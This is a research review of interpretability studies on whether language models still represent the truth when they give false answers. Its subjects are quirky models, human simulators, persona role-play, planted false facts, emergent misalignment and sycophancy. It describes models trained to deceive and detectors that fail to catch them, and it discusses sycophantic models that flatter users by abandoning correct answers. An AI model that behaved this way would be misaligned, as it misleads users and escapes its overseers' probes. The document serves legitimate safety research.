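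Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors might be relying on the names in the examples. Every normal example contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could do well by checking the activations for any sign of "Alice". They replaced the two names with 16 for people who answer correctly and 16 for people who answer like Bob. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the truthful names, then tested them on hard questions with the other 12 truthful names and 12 of the names that call for Bob's errors. In Mistral 7B, this made detection harder on most tasks, often much harder. Detection improved only on modular addition, which the model had failed to learn properly.

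Varying the names doesn't entirely solve the problem. The language model had trained on all the names, so it may still compute a signal for "one of the people who answer like Bob". The detectors' scores are consistent with this. With activations and the Mahalanobis distance, the average score for Mistral was 0.83 on questions where both kinds of person give the same answer and 0.79 where they differ. A detector of false answers should do better when the answers differ, while one that detects which persona or rule the model is using would do about equally well on both sets of questions.

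Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, which is closer to a general detector of falsehood. It averaged only 0.64 in Mistral, perhaps because Bob's mistakes have too little in common with ordinary misconceptions.

Detection worked well on arithmetic in both Mistral and Llama 3.1 8B, with scores averaging about 0.9. On city populations, the average was 0.91 in Mistral and 0.49 in Llama. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the easy answers in this dataset were nearly all "true" and the hard ones nearly all "false", which could impair any detector. On sentiment, detectors averaged about 0.5 in both models.

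Llama had not learned Bob's behaviour properly on some tasks, so a detector's failure on those tasks is uninformative. But it had learned to answer differently for the two groups on populations and sentiment, and detectors still did poorly. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, looked for the cause in Llama's activations in an earlier report, *mad research update 2*. Detection succeeded when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall spread, and these averages were closer together in Llama. The researchers concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that their methods wouldn't reliably catch, and gave the work a lower priority.

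Some of the detectors estimated how the output would change if the researchers altered each part of the network, which should reveal whether the model is using a different process. But according to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these methods consistently did better than detectors that used only activations. Scoring a whole batch of test questions together did help, but it can't catch the first case of an unexpected behaviour, which is the case that matters for a vault with one diamond.

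### How far a quirky model resembles a human simulator

A quirky model answering as Bob shares an essential feature with a human simulator: it gives a false answer because training rewarded that answer. The experiments show that such training does not necessarily remove the truth from the activations, and that a probe trained on other examples can often recover it. If probes had failed here, we would have little reason to expect them to work on a real simulator. Their success is weaker evidence, because several features of the design make it easier for the model to retain the truth and for a probe to find it.

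Most importantly, half of the training consists of Alice's correct answers, so a model that stopped computing the truth would do badly on that half. Johnston and colleagues observed that their models often learned Alice's answers first and only later learned to answer differently for Bob. They fine-tuned on hard questions as well as easy ones, so the models had received correct labels for the kind of question later used to test detection. In the vault example, this would be like having an additional grader who always knows where the diamond is, and a developer with such a grader would have much less need for a probe.

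A pretrained model may already represent most of these facts, and Alice's labels may only teach it when to report them. This is plausible for capitals or the sentiment of a review, but it doesn't explain why the model would still represent the truth after long training on wrong answers alone. The fine-tuning method may also matter. Paulo and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The model's original computation of the truth would probably survive LoRA more easily than a method that changes every weight.

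Testing a model trained only on mistakes would remove Alice's influence. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two copies of each of five models, one only on correct answers and the other only on plausible wrong ones, with no persona to signal when to be truthful. In four of the models, a probe could tell almost perfectly which copy the activations came from, starting at one of the first three layers. But Zolfaghari didn't test whether the copy trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones.

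Even the difference between the copies is hard to interpret. LoRA fine-tuning left a trace whatever the data contained, and a probe could detect it from the first layer with an AUROC of 0.99 or more. Zolfaghari found that this trace was largely separate from the difference between honest and dishonest training. But the probe for that difference fell to near chance when the questions were reworded, so it was probably detecting something tied to their original wording.

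The names also make a quirky model easier to examine, because they mark the contexts in which the model is truthful, and researchers train their probes and detectors on those contexts. A human simulator has no such contexts, because it gives the grader's answer to every question. A probe trained on easy questions would face the same ambiguity as Marks and Tegmark's truth direction, and without Alice's contexts there would be no guarantee that the model used the truth at all.

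Anomaly detection would work even less well. It detects when a model switches from one process to another, but a simulator may use the same process on easy questions, where the grader is right, and on hard ones, where the grader is wrong. In that case, the detector would not flag the hard questions. The method suits a different problem, in which a model is usually truthful but occasionally isn't.

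Bob's errors are also simpler than a person's. The easiest way to work out that he would accept 244 as the product of 12 and 12 is to calculate the correct answer, 144, and change the first digit. Someone deceived by a camera forms a false belief from the picture without first working out the truth. This difference can't fully explain the probes' success, because they also worked on tasks where Bob's rule of thumb doesn't obviously require the correct answer. In Mamba, they did better on those tasks on average than on arithmetic, and the difference-of-averages probe scored 0.90 on hemispheres and 0.98 on sentiment. But the model could also answer these tasks well, and Alice's half of the training still rewarded it for computing the correct answers.

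No name in the prompt marks when a human grader is mistaken, so a model might learn the grader's mistakes on some questions while answering others correctly. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) came closer to this situation by training models on mixtures of unreliable and accurate labels, with no persona to distinguish them. They measured the models' answers but did not look for a separate representation of the labeller's errors.

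## Role-playing historical figures and what changes inside the model

Bob's errors were arbitrary, so a quirky model could learn them only from its fine-tuning. But a language model has already learned a good deal about real people's mistakes from training text written by and about them. Charles Darwin, for example, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether carries light waves. A model playing Darwin will agree, although the same model rejects the aether when it answers as an ordinary assistant. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing such a character changes a model's truth judgments or only what it says.

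Their 15 main personas are ten historical people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 120 statements of each of several kinds. Four of these kinds differ in whether the statement is true and whether the persona would accept it:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
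| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between believed falsehoods, such as the one about the aether, and rejected falsehoods, such as the one about the Sun. Both kinds are false and concern similar topics, so a difference in how the model treats them can't be due to whether they are true. If playing Darwin raises the truth score of the first kind but not the second, it is probably because Darwin would accept only the first.

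A model may still represent falsehoods the historical figure believed as more plausible than those the figure rejected, since serious people once argued for the believed ones in print, while some of the rejected ones are invented historical claims. The researchers therefore compared how much the readings for each kind changed when the model took on the persona, which would cancel out any fixed difference in plausibility. They also read both kinds under the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) takes a similar precaution, because a probe trained on honest answers under one prompt and false ones under another may only distinguish the prompts.

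The truth scores come from a logistic probe trained on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements. Fine-tuning can shift or stretch a probe's raw scores, so Sturgeon and colleagues converted them to a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − f) / (t − f)

Here s is the raw score of one statement, and f and t are the average raw scores of false and true statements in the same model. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 2, a statement that scores −1 gets (−1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 0.25. A calibrated score of 0 means the statement looks as false as an average falsehood, and 1 means it looks as true as an average truth. The lift is the calibrated score after an intervention minus the score before it. The researchers trained a new probe on the new activations when an intervention changed the model's weights, and kept the original probe when it used only a prompt.

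### Prompts, examples and fine-tuning

The researchers put Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, into character in four ways, including a persona prompt, in-context examples and fine-tuning. The prompt described the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge. The in-context examples were up to 32 questions with biographical answers that never named the person. For fine-tuning, another model wrote 300 answers in character for each persona.

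*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) introduces the fourth way, a method for giving an AI assistant a lasting character. The method starts with a short list of first-person statements about the character. A teacher model reads the list and writes replies in character, and training makes the student model prefer these to its own usual replies. The student then writes about itself and talks to itself as the character, and trains on the results. Maiya and colleagues found that characters instilled this way held up better than prompted ones against attempts to break the role-play.

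With the persona prompt, the model answered every question about its identity in character, and after fine-tuning it did so 98% of the time. In-context examples worked less well. With all 32, the model answered in character 50% of the time on average, and the examples failed completely for some obscure figures.

Even so, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the persona would believe by only 0.05, to 0.43, while truths the persona would accept scored 0.86. The believed falsehoods therefore scored about 0.38 before the training, so the probe already rated old scientific theories as less false than an average falsehood.

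All four methods nevertheless affected believed falsehoods differently from rejected ones. Sturgeon and colleagues call this difference the protection gap:

protection gap = change in believed falsehoods − change in rejected falsehoods

| Method | Protection gap in Llama, layer 56 (raw probe units) | Personas with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 0.86 | 15 of 15 |
| 32 in-context examples | 0.46 | 15 of 15 |
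| Fine-tuning | 0.93 | 15 of 15 |
| Open Character Training | 0.56 | 14 of 15 |

The gap arises mainly because truth scores fall when the model is in character, and they fall least for falsehoods the character believed. The gap doesn't mean that the probe starts to rate those falsehoods as true. In a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the gaps on the calibrated scale were 0.03 with the prompt, 0.03 with the examples, 0.09 with fine-tuning and 0.05 with Open Character Training. The fine-tuned models also ran with the persona prompt, which alone produced a gap of 0.86 in Llama, so the fine-tuning may have added little.

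It's also unclear how much of the shift depends on the particular persona. At layer 30 of Llama, 32 facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88, but facts about other historical figures produced 0.67, and encyclopedia facts with no biography produced 0.33. A generally historical setting could therefore account for much of the gap. But layer 30 is a poor place to measure this, because the probe was trained on plain text and did no better than chance on text in chat format in layers 24 to 30, compared with an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. In Qwen, where the probe worked well in chat format, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap.

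### A separate direction for what the persona would accept

If a model represented "Darwin would accept this" as a weaker form of "this is true", a probe for one would partly detect the other. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish believed from rejected falsehoods, and it was 95.2% accurate. They then compared its direction, e, with the truth direction, w:

cosine = (e · w) / (length of e × length of w)

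A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The measured cosine was −0.003, whereas the cosine of two random directions would typically differ from 0 by about 0.023. The truth probe's raw scores fit this result, averaging 0.41 for truths the persona would accept, −1.10 for falsehoods it would accept and −0.97 for falsehoods it would reject. Whether the persona would accept a falsehood therefore made almost no difference to the falsehood's truth score.

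The low cosine needs careful interpretation because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Both groups of statements are also false, so a signal that tracked only truth couldn't have helped the second probe separate them. The result still counts against the possibility that the model represented the persona's acceptance as a kind of truth. If it had, the falsehoods the persona believed would have scored higher along the truth direction, and the second probe could have used that difference.

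It is less certain that the second probe detects beliefs attributed to Darwin. The falsehoods he would believe include many superseded theories, while those he would reject include invented events and ideas that were already discredited. A probe could distinguish the two groups by whether a claim was once respectable, regardless of the persona. A stricter test would keep the statement the same and change the persona. Darwin would reject the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, but an Athenian chronicler would probably accept it, so a probe for attributed belief should give different readings for the two personas.

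With that reservation, the result resembles the case in which a human simulator would be easiest to catch, where the model represents the truth and the grader's belief separately. But Sturgeon and colleagues only read the two directions and didn't change them during a run, so the experiment doesn't show which one the model's answers depend on. In the prompts about Anna's cup, a probe could perfectly read a distinction that was absent from the subspace controlling the answer.

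### Challenging the model

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested behaviour, adapting methods from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) for measuring how deeply a model believes something. In the challenge test, the researchers write a false claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it. The user replies "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and another model judges whether the first one stands by the claim. In the generalization test, the user instead asks a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model reasons from it.

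| Llama 3.3 70B | Falsehoods tested | Defended when challenged | Used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned personas | Believed by the persona | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | Believed by the persona | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 13 topics, including everyday facts | 56% | 82% |

When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin withdrew the claim but stayed in character, saying the subject was outside a naturalist's competence. This could be good acting, since the persona prompt describes Darwin as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, but modesty can't explain the whole pattern. The fine-tuned personas defended a claim 65% of the time when it was true and the persona would accept it, 14% when it was false but the persona would believe it, and 0.5% when it was false and the persona would reject it.

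The probe and the challenge test also agree somewhat on individual statements. The fine-tuned personas defended about 7% of believed falsehoods whose truth score was one standard deviation below the average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it held for 14 of the 15 personas.

### When training changes the truth readings

Sturgeon and colleagues report that Open Character Training produced protection gaps of 0.124 at layer 30 of Llama and 0.201 at layer 56, both on the calibrated scale. These gaps are not directly comparable with the lift of 0.05 for ordinary fine-tuning. Measured the same way at layer 56, the gap for ordinary fine-tuning was within 0.04 of zero. Character training therefore moved the persona's falsehoods towards the truth, relative to falsehoods the persona would reject.

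Character training also worked in the other direction, lowering the scores of modern truths that the persona's period rejected, such as continental drift for Darwin, by 0.146 relative to truths that the period accepted. In conversation, the character-trained models denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Prompts, examples and ordinary fine-tuning didn't selectively lower the scores of such truths. The effects in both directions were smaller in Qwen, where only 10 of the 15 personas showed the relative drop for modern truths.

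Training also rotated the truth direction. At layer 56, the old and new directions were about 66 degrees apart after Open Character Training (average cosine 0.40) and about 35 degrees apart after ordinary fine-tuning (0.82). With the original model's probe and calibration, the gap of 0.201 shrank to about 0.04. When the researchers kept the old direction but recalculated the averages for true and false statements, the gap rose to 0.39. A developer who kept using a probe from before the training could therefore miss most of the change, mainly because the calibration would be out of date.

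The retrained probe might have picked up the persona's acceptance instead of truth. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues removed the acceptance direction from the activations, and 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen. The acceptance and truth directions were still almost perpendicular after the training, with a cosine between 0.04 and 0.06. Deep character training evidently moves the statements the persona would accept along the truth direction, so the two readings agree more often even though the directions stay separate. This separation remains under light imitation but is less useful when training changes the model's own outlook, because a truth probe then partly reproduces the persona's mistakes.

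Emergent misalignment, a broad change of character that can follow narrow harmful training, had a larger effect. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice, after which it gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions on other subjects. At layer 56, scores rose by an average of 0.28 for falsehoods that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, but by only 0.01 for everyday false facts.

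The 56% in the table covers all 13 topics, while the 0.28 comes from only two of them. The misaligned model also defended everyday falsehoods at high rates, although their truth scores had hardly moved, so a change in its truth judgments can't fully explain why it defended claims so often. The rate wasn't high for every kind of claim, since the model defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time.

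The personas and the misaligned models differed in the amount of training as well as in the falsehoods tested. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained Llama to play Ada Lovelace with 7,049 examples, as many as the misaligned model had received. The lift was 0.17 for Lovelace's falsehoods and 0.44 for the misaligned model's. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its falsehoods, and the misaligned model defended 46%. With 4,000 examples, Lovelace's lift was −0.03. The difference between the two Lovelace results makes it hard to conclude much from a lift of 0.05.

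Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on in-character answers selects a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview. They support this with the cosine between the old and new truth directions, which was 0.58 in the misaligned Llama and 0.97 for the fine-tuned personas. But they measured the 0.58 at layer 56 and the 0.97 at layer 30. At layer 56, the personas averaged 0.82, and Open Character Training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did. The amount of rotation therefore doesn't show how far a model's judgments have moved.

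Emergent misalignment may also be a persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a feature that steers a model towards misalignment and is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. But when *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had models play eight toxic characters, none of them reproduced the answers that misaligned models gave to a questionnaire about moral values. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied and that its internal signs are inconsistent. The misaligned models' truth scores did change, but it isn't settled whether this reflects a new outlook or a role that the model plays more persistently.

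### Facts planted in a model

Slocum and colleagues studied single false facts instead of whole characters. They planted 24 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One method was a persuasive system prompt. Another was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the claim as true. A third method, editing specific weights, mostly failed to produce coherent beliefs.

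Their tests measure whether a model uses the planted fact in related tasks, keeps to it under pressure, and represents it the way it represents true facts. One planted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that had absorbed this should use it when writing code for an oven and still hold to it after four turns of argument from another model. Models given the planted facts in a prompt used them in related tasks but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on documents containing the facts mostly kept them, except for the most obviously false ones.

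For most of the facts, the prompt alone made a standard truth probe rate the false claim as true and the correct one as false. This seems to conflict with the small effect of persona prompts, but Slocum and colleagues' prompts describe a different world, while a persona prompt describes a different speaker and leaves the facts alone. A probe that tracks what is true in the context would respond to the first kind of prompt and not the second, and the probes for the omniscient reader's label may work this way. Training can also make prompted facts more robust. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents about many different facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a tag. On some tests but not others, this made prompted facts nearly as robust as facts taught by training on documents about each one separately.

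Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play can also reverse a probe's readings, using scripted conversations in which the model appeared to make the claims itself. Openly fictional science-fiction stories had much less effect, and the reversals were stronger in larger versions of Gemma. A persona prompt may work more like these stories than like the conversations, which present the model as having already argued for the claim.

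In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, researchers tried to give Qwen3-32B a mistaken belief about biochemistry by training it on about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3 held the belief and that the belief was false. The model learned that Qwen3 was supposed to believe this, but it gave the mistaken answer only some of the time. It did so more often when the prompt told it that it was Qwen3 or asked it to play Qwen3. It adopted harmful mistakes, such as one about a toxic compound, much less often. A human simulator would likewise have to answer with a belief that it represents as false, and knowing about the belief was usually not enough to make this model do that. The researchers tested only the model's answers, so the experiment doesn't show how the model stored the mistaken belief and the correct one.

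Slocum and colleagues also looked for any direction that would reveal a planted falsehood. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and included 20 topics they had left alone. They trained probes to separate truths from falsehoods on all but one topic, then tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but this may be partly because the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

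The probes missed all the false facts about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. The first failure is unsurprising, because the model had never learned what really happened. The second is more worrying for anyone hoping to detect a human simulator, because the original training data contradicted those claims, and a grader's mistakes are more likely to resemble plausible news than a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

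How the training data presents a falsehood also affects whether the model continues to represent the truth. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent facts, using two sets of answers for each. For one set, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent description of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only questions and answers. Both sets taught it to assert the falsehood, but it absorbed the falsehood more deeply from the second set, after which a truth probe in most cases rated the false version above the true one.

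With the first set, models in which the probe still favoured the truth gave more misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 across the facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misalignment comes from asserting what the model still represents as false. Sturgeon and colleagues instead found that misaligned models had come to rate some falsehoods as more true. The two results can be compatible, because the first concerns the specific fact a model was trained on and the second concerns topics outside the training.

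Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models only on wrong answers, in subjects such as maths and cooking, without anything like Alice's half of the data, which rewarded correct answers. Zolfaghari's similar experiment had left open whether such models retain the right answers. These models answered open questions wrongly but still assigned higher probability to the correct option in multiple-choice questions. However, the truth probe separated right from wrong answers less well the more wrong the training data was. All of this training used LoRA, which may have helped the models retain the correct answers.

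A grader's labels could resemble either of the two sets of answers about recent facts. If the grader's mistakes are isolated, a model may learn to repeat them while still representing the truth. If they follow from one coherent misunderstanding, the model could come to represent that misunderstanding as true, and a truth probe's output would then match the grader's labels.

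## Agreeing with a mistaken user

Language models often give up a correct answer because the user has stated a wrong opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is the closest everyday behaviour to human simulation. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier findings that people and the models trained to predict their preferences give higher ratings to replies that affirm the user. Ordinary training therefore rewards agreement even when the user is wrong, which is enough to produce sycophancy.

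*THESIS-MoE* (2026) counts an answer as sycophantic only if it changes because the user stated a belief, not merely if it agrees with the user. It checks this by asking the same question with the opinion neutralised. The comparison with a human simulator is limited because the user states the belief in the prompt, while a grader is usually absent from the conversation.

### Override and updating

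Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds that they think it is Sydney. The model answers "Sydney", although it would otherwise have said "Canberra". On one explanation, override, the model still represents Canberra as correct, and a later stage of the computation replaces it with the user's answer. On the other, updating, the model treats the user's opinion as evidence and comes to represent Sydney as correct, so there is no hidden disagreement left to find. The two make different predictions about a truth probe:

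| When the probe reads the activations | Override | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user's remark | Canberra | Canberra |
| After the remark, as the model works out its answer | Canberra until the last layers | Shifts to Sydney |
| After the model has answered "Sydney" | Still Canberra | Sydney |

A reading taken before the user's remark can't distinguish between them, because these models process text in one direction and nothing the user adds later can alter the activations at earlier words. A probe that finds Canberra there shows only that the model knew the answer beforehand. Readings taken after the remark are informative on questions where the model then agreed with the user.

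Some researchers label their data on the assumption that a model keeps its original belief when it agrees with a mistaken user. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* treats the model's answer to a question asked without a user's opinion as its true belief, and labels the model deceptive if it later agrees with a user who prefers a different answer. That label is wrong if the model's belief has changed.

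### The layers where the answer shifts

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models of about seven billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Before each question, they inserted an opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose that option 46.6% to 95.1% of the time, with an average of 63.7%. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, and a model that guessed at random would agree 25% of the time.

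To find where the answer shifts, Wang and colleagues used a logit lens. This takes the activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to them, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. The result is a score for each of the four options, which they rescaled:

decision score of an option = (its score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

For example, if the four scores were 2, 5, 3 and 1, the decision scores would be 0.25, 1, 0.5 and 0. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's stood out in the first ten layers. The runs diverged between layers 16 and 19, with the correct answer coming to score higher when the user gave no opinion and the user's answer coming to score higher when they gave one.

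Despite the paper's title, this result seems to fit updating better than override. Wang and colleagues observe that the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer once the user had stated an opinion, so the lens found nothing for a later stage to override. The evidence is weak, though, because a logit lens detects only what the model is preparing to output and would miss a judgment stored in another form.

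They also copied activations from a run without an opinion into a run with one, which reduced Llama's agreement by 36%. The reverse swap raised agreement to 47%. But they made the swaps at Llama's last layer, where copying activations would transfer the answer whichever explanation is correct.

Their behavioural results suggest that the models were not updating on the user's opinion as evidence. A model that did so should give more weight to a professor than to a beginner, but the user's claimed expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model. Models responded more to grammatical person, agreeing about 13.6 points more often when the user stated a belief in the first person than when the prompt attributed it to someone else with the same credentials.

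### A signal that the user is wrong

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) makes the strongest case that models override their own judgment when they agree with a mistaken user. Pandey tested twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. He measured how much each attention head's output differed between users' wrong and right opinions on trivia questions, and how much it differed between false and true statements with no user involved. Mostly the same heads differed most in both comparisons. The median overlap was 67%, and in Gemma-2-2B the two comparisons shared 13 of their top 15 heads.

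When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help the model disagree. But if only these heads represented a statement as false, accuracy should have fallen, so the model may also store that judgment elsewhere.

Training against sycophancy seems to leave this signal in place but change what the models do with it. Meta's further training of Llama-3.1-70B, released as Llama-3.3-70B, cut agreement from 39% to 3.5%, while the overlap fell only from 57 to 51 of the top 72 heads. Pandey also used 1,000 pairs of replies to train two smaller models to prefer the reply in each pair that resisted the user. Agreement fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to tell wrong opinions from right ones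 still distinguished false statements from true ones about as well as before.

Pandey concludes that sycophantic models register the error and agree anyway. However, the signal is averaged over all the prompts with wrong opinions, and Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of those opinions and Llama-3.3-70B over 96%. The average could be strong even if the signal vanished whenever a model agreed with the user, as it would if the model had updated its own judgment. The experiments therefore show that models can represent a user's claim as false and that doing so helps them resist it, but not that they represent a claim as false when they accept it.

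*The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) comes closer to testing that. It trained a truth probe on neutral prompts, then measured how far a model's explanation departed from the probe's reading when a user pressed a wrong answer. If the override explanation is right, this gap should be large in sycophantic replies and small in the others. The gap detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 in Qwen3-1.7B. The Gemma result gives the override explanation some support, but the Qwen result could be due to chance. In Llama and Qwen, either the model's judgment changed under pressure, or the probe worked less well on prompts unlike its training prompts.

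### Probes for giving way

Other probes detect whether the model gives in to the user rather than whether the user is wrong. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B the questions in TruthfulQA, then challenged their answers with user replies such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Gemma abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama 51.7%. Of all Gemma's answers, the challenge changed 21% from right to wrong but also 11% from wrong to right.

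A probe on Gemma's residual stream distinguished sycophantic from non-sycophantic conversations with 99.6% accuracy. In the example Genadi and colleagues give, though, the two conversations differ only in the model's second reply, and the sycophantic reply begins with an apology. A probe could do well just by detecting the apology.

Steering the best attention heads away from the sycophancy direction reduced the share of abandoned answers to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Steering along random directions also reduced Llama's share, to 42.7%, so part of its improvement came from the disturbance alone. Genadi and colleagues then compared the sycophancy direction in Gemma with a truthful direction from earlier work on single questions. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22 and shared about a third of their top 32 heads. Steering along the truthful direction made both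 the first and second answers more accurate but left the share of abandoned answers unchanged.

If the model gave way simply because its truth judgment changed, strengthening that judgment should have made it give way less often. The result therefore modestly favours override, or at least a process of deferring that is partly separate from judging truth. But Genadi and colleagues didn't read the truthful direction while the model was changing its answer, so they can't tell whether it kept its original judgment. Their overlap is lower than Pandey's partly because Pandey compared users who were wrong with users who were right, which made the model's knowledge of the answer part of the comparison.

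Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked whether models give in to users on facts in the same way as on opinions. In each conversation, the user pushed back after the model had either corrected a false claim or declined to take sides on a matter of opinion. For each kind of conversation, Baez and colleagues collected 500 replies in which the model gave in and 500 in which it didn't, and trained probes on the activations at the end of the replies.

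| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The scores are AUROCs. In Gemma, a probe for giving way on facts mostly works for giving way on opinions, and vice versa. The steering directions for the two have a cosine of 0.84. In Llama, the probes transfer poorly and the cosine is −0.11. Matters of opinion have no correct answer, so a process that handles both kinds alike probably doesn't depend on revising a judgment of fact. Gemma's result is therefore weak evidence that the model overrides its judgment rather than revising it, while Llama's is compatible with either explanation. But the probes were applied to finished replies, so the similarity in Gemma may only reflect similar words of agreement.

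Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to detect sycophancy in cases where the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question. The probe scored an AUROC of 1.000 when these suggestions were reworded, but only about 0.8 when the user instead objected after the model had answered. In those later objections, the probe's original threshold classified only about half of the replies correctly.

### Giving way in the course of reasoning

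Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so researchers can track how the answer changes. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four such models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each conversation included some personal context before the user asked a science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly more than half the time without this pressure.

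To find the sentences that committed a model to the user's answer, Duszenko restarted the reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share of correct answers without the sentence − share with it

Duszenko measured a sentence's importance by how much including it lowered the share of runs that ended correctly. If 15 of 20 runs ended correctly without the sentence but only 4 of 20 did with it, its importance would be 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Sentences with an importance of at least 0.5 were called sycophantic anchors. In Llama-8B, 87% of the sycophantic answers had such an anchor, usually early in the reasoning. Of the anchors classified, 41% gave plausible but incorrect reasons for the user's answer.

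In one conversation, the user says that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks what happens where tectonic plates meet and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The correct answer is earthquakes and volcanoes. At first, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the user's, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two was +5.4. In its fifth sentence, the model mentioned the village and leaned towards tidal waves, and the logarithm fell to −2.4. If these are natural logarithms, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the correct answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

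Probes also detected little at the end of the prompt, where they predicted whether the model would give way with 55% to 68% accuracy, compared with 73% to 78% at the anchor. Duszenko calls the lower figures close to chance, though 68% is well above it. On the whole, the model didn't settle on its answer when it read the user's opinion, but moved towards that answer while reasoning.

Duszenko suggests, but didn't test, that a sycophantic model suppresses its knowledge of the correct answer, which would be override. The example looks more like a form of updating in which the model's own reasoning convinces it of the user's answer. But the falling odds measure only what the model was about to say, so it might still have kept a separate judgment about which answer was correct.

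*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes a pattern closer to override. It examined cases where a reasoning model resisted pressure in its chain of thought but gave in to it in its final answer. In 84% of these cases, the correct option was still the most probable answer immediately after the reasoning. This also measures the model's output rather than its judgment of what is true, but it shows that a model can give in after it has finished reasoning. Both processes may occur, even within one model.

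### Users, experts and textbooks

If models update on what they read, they should also defer to people other than the user. Shapira and colleagues tested this with four frontier models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option that another model had judged plausible. They attributed the sentence to the user, to an unnamed third party, or to a more credible source, such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

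The credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option. These results seem to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that expertise hardly matters, but Wang and colleagues tested much smaller, older models and varied the expertise that users claimed for themselves.

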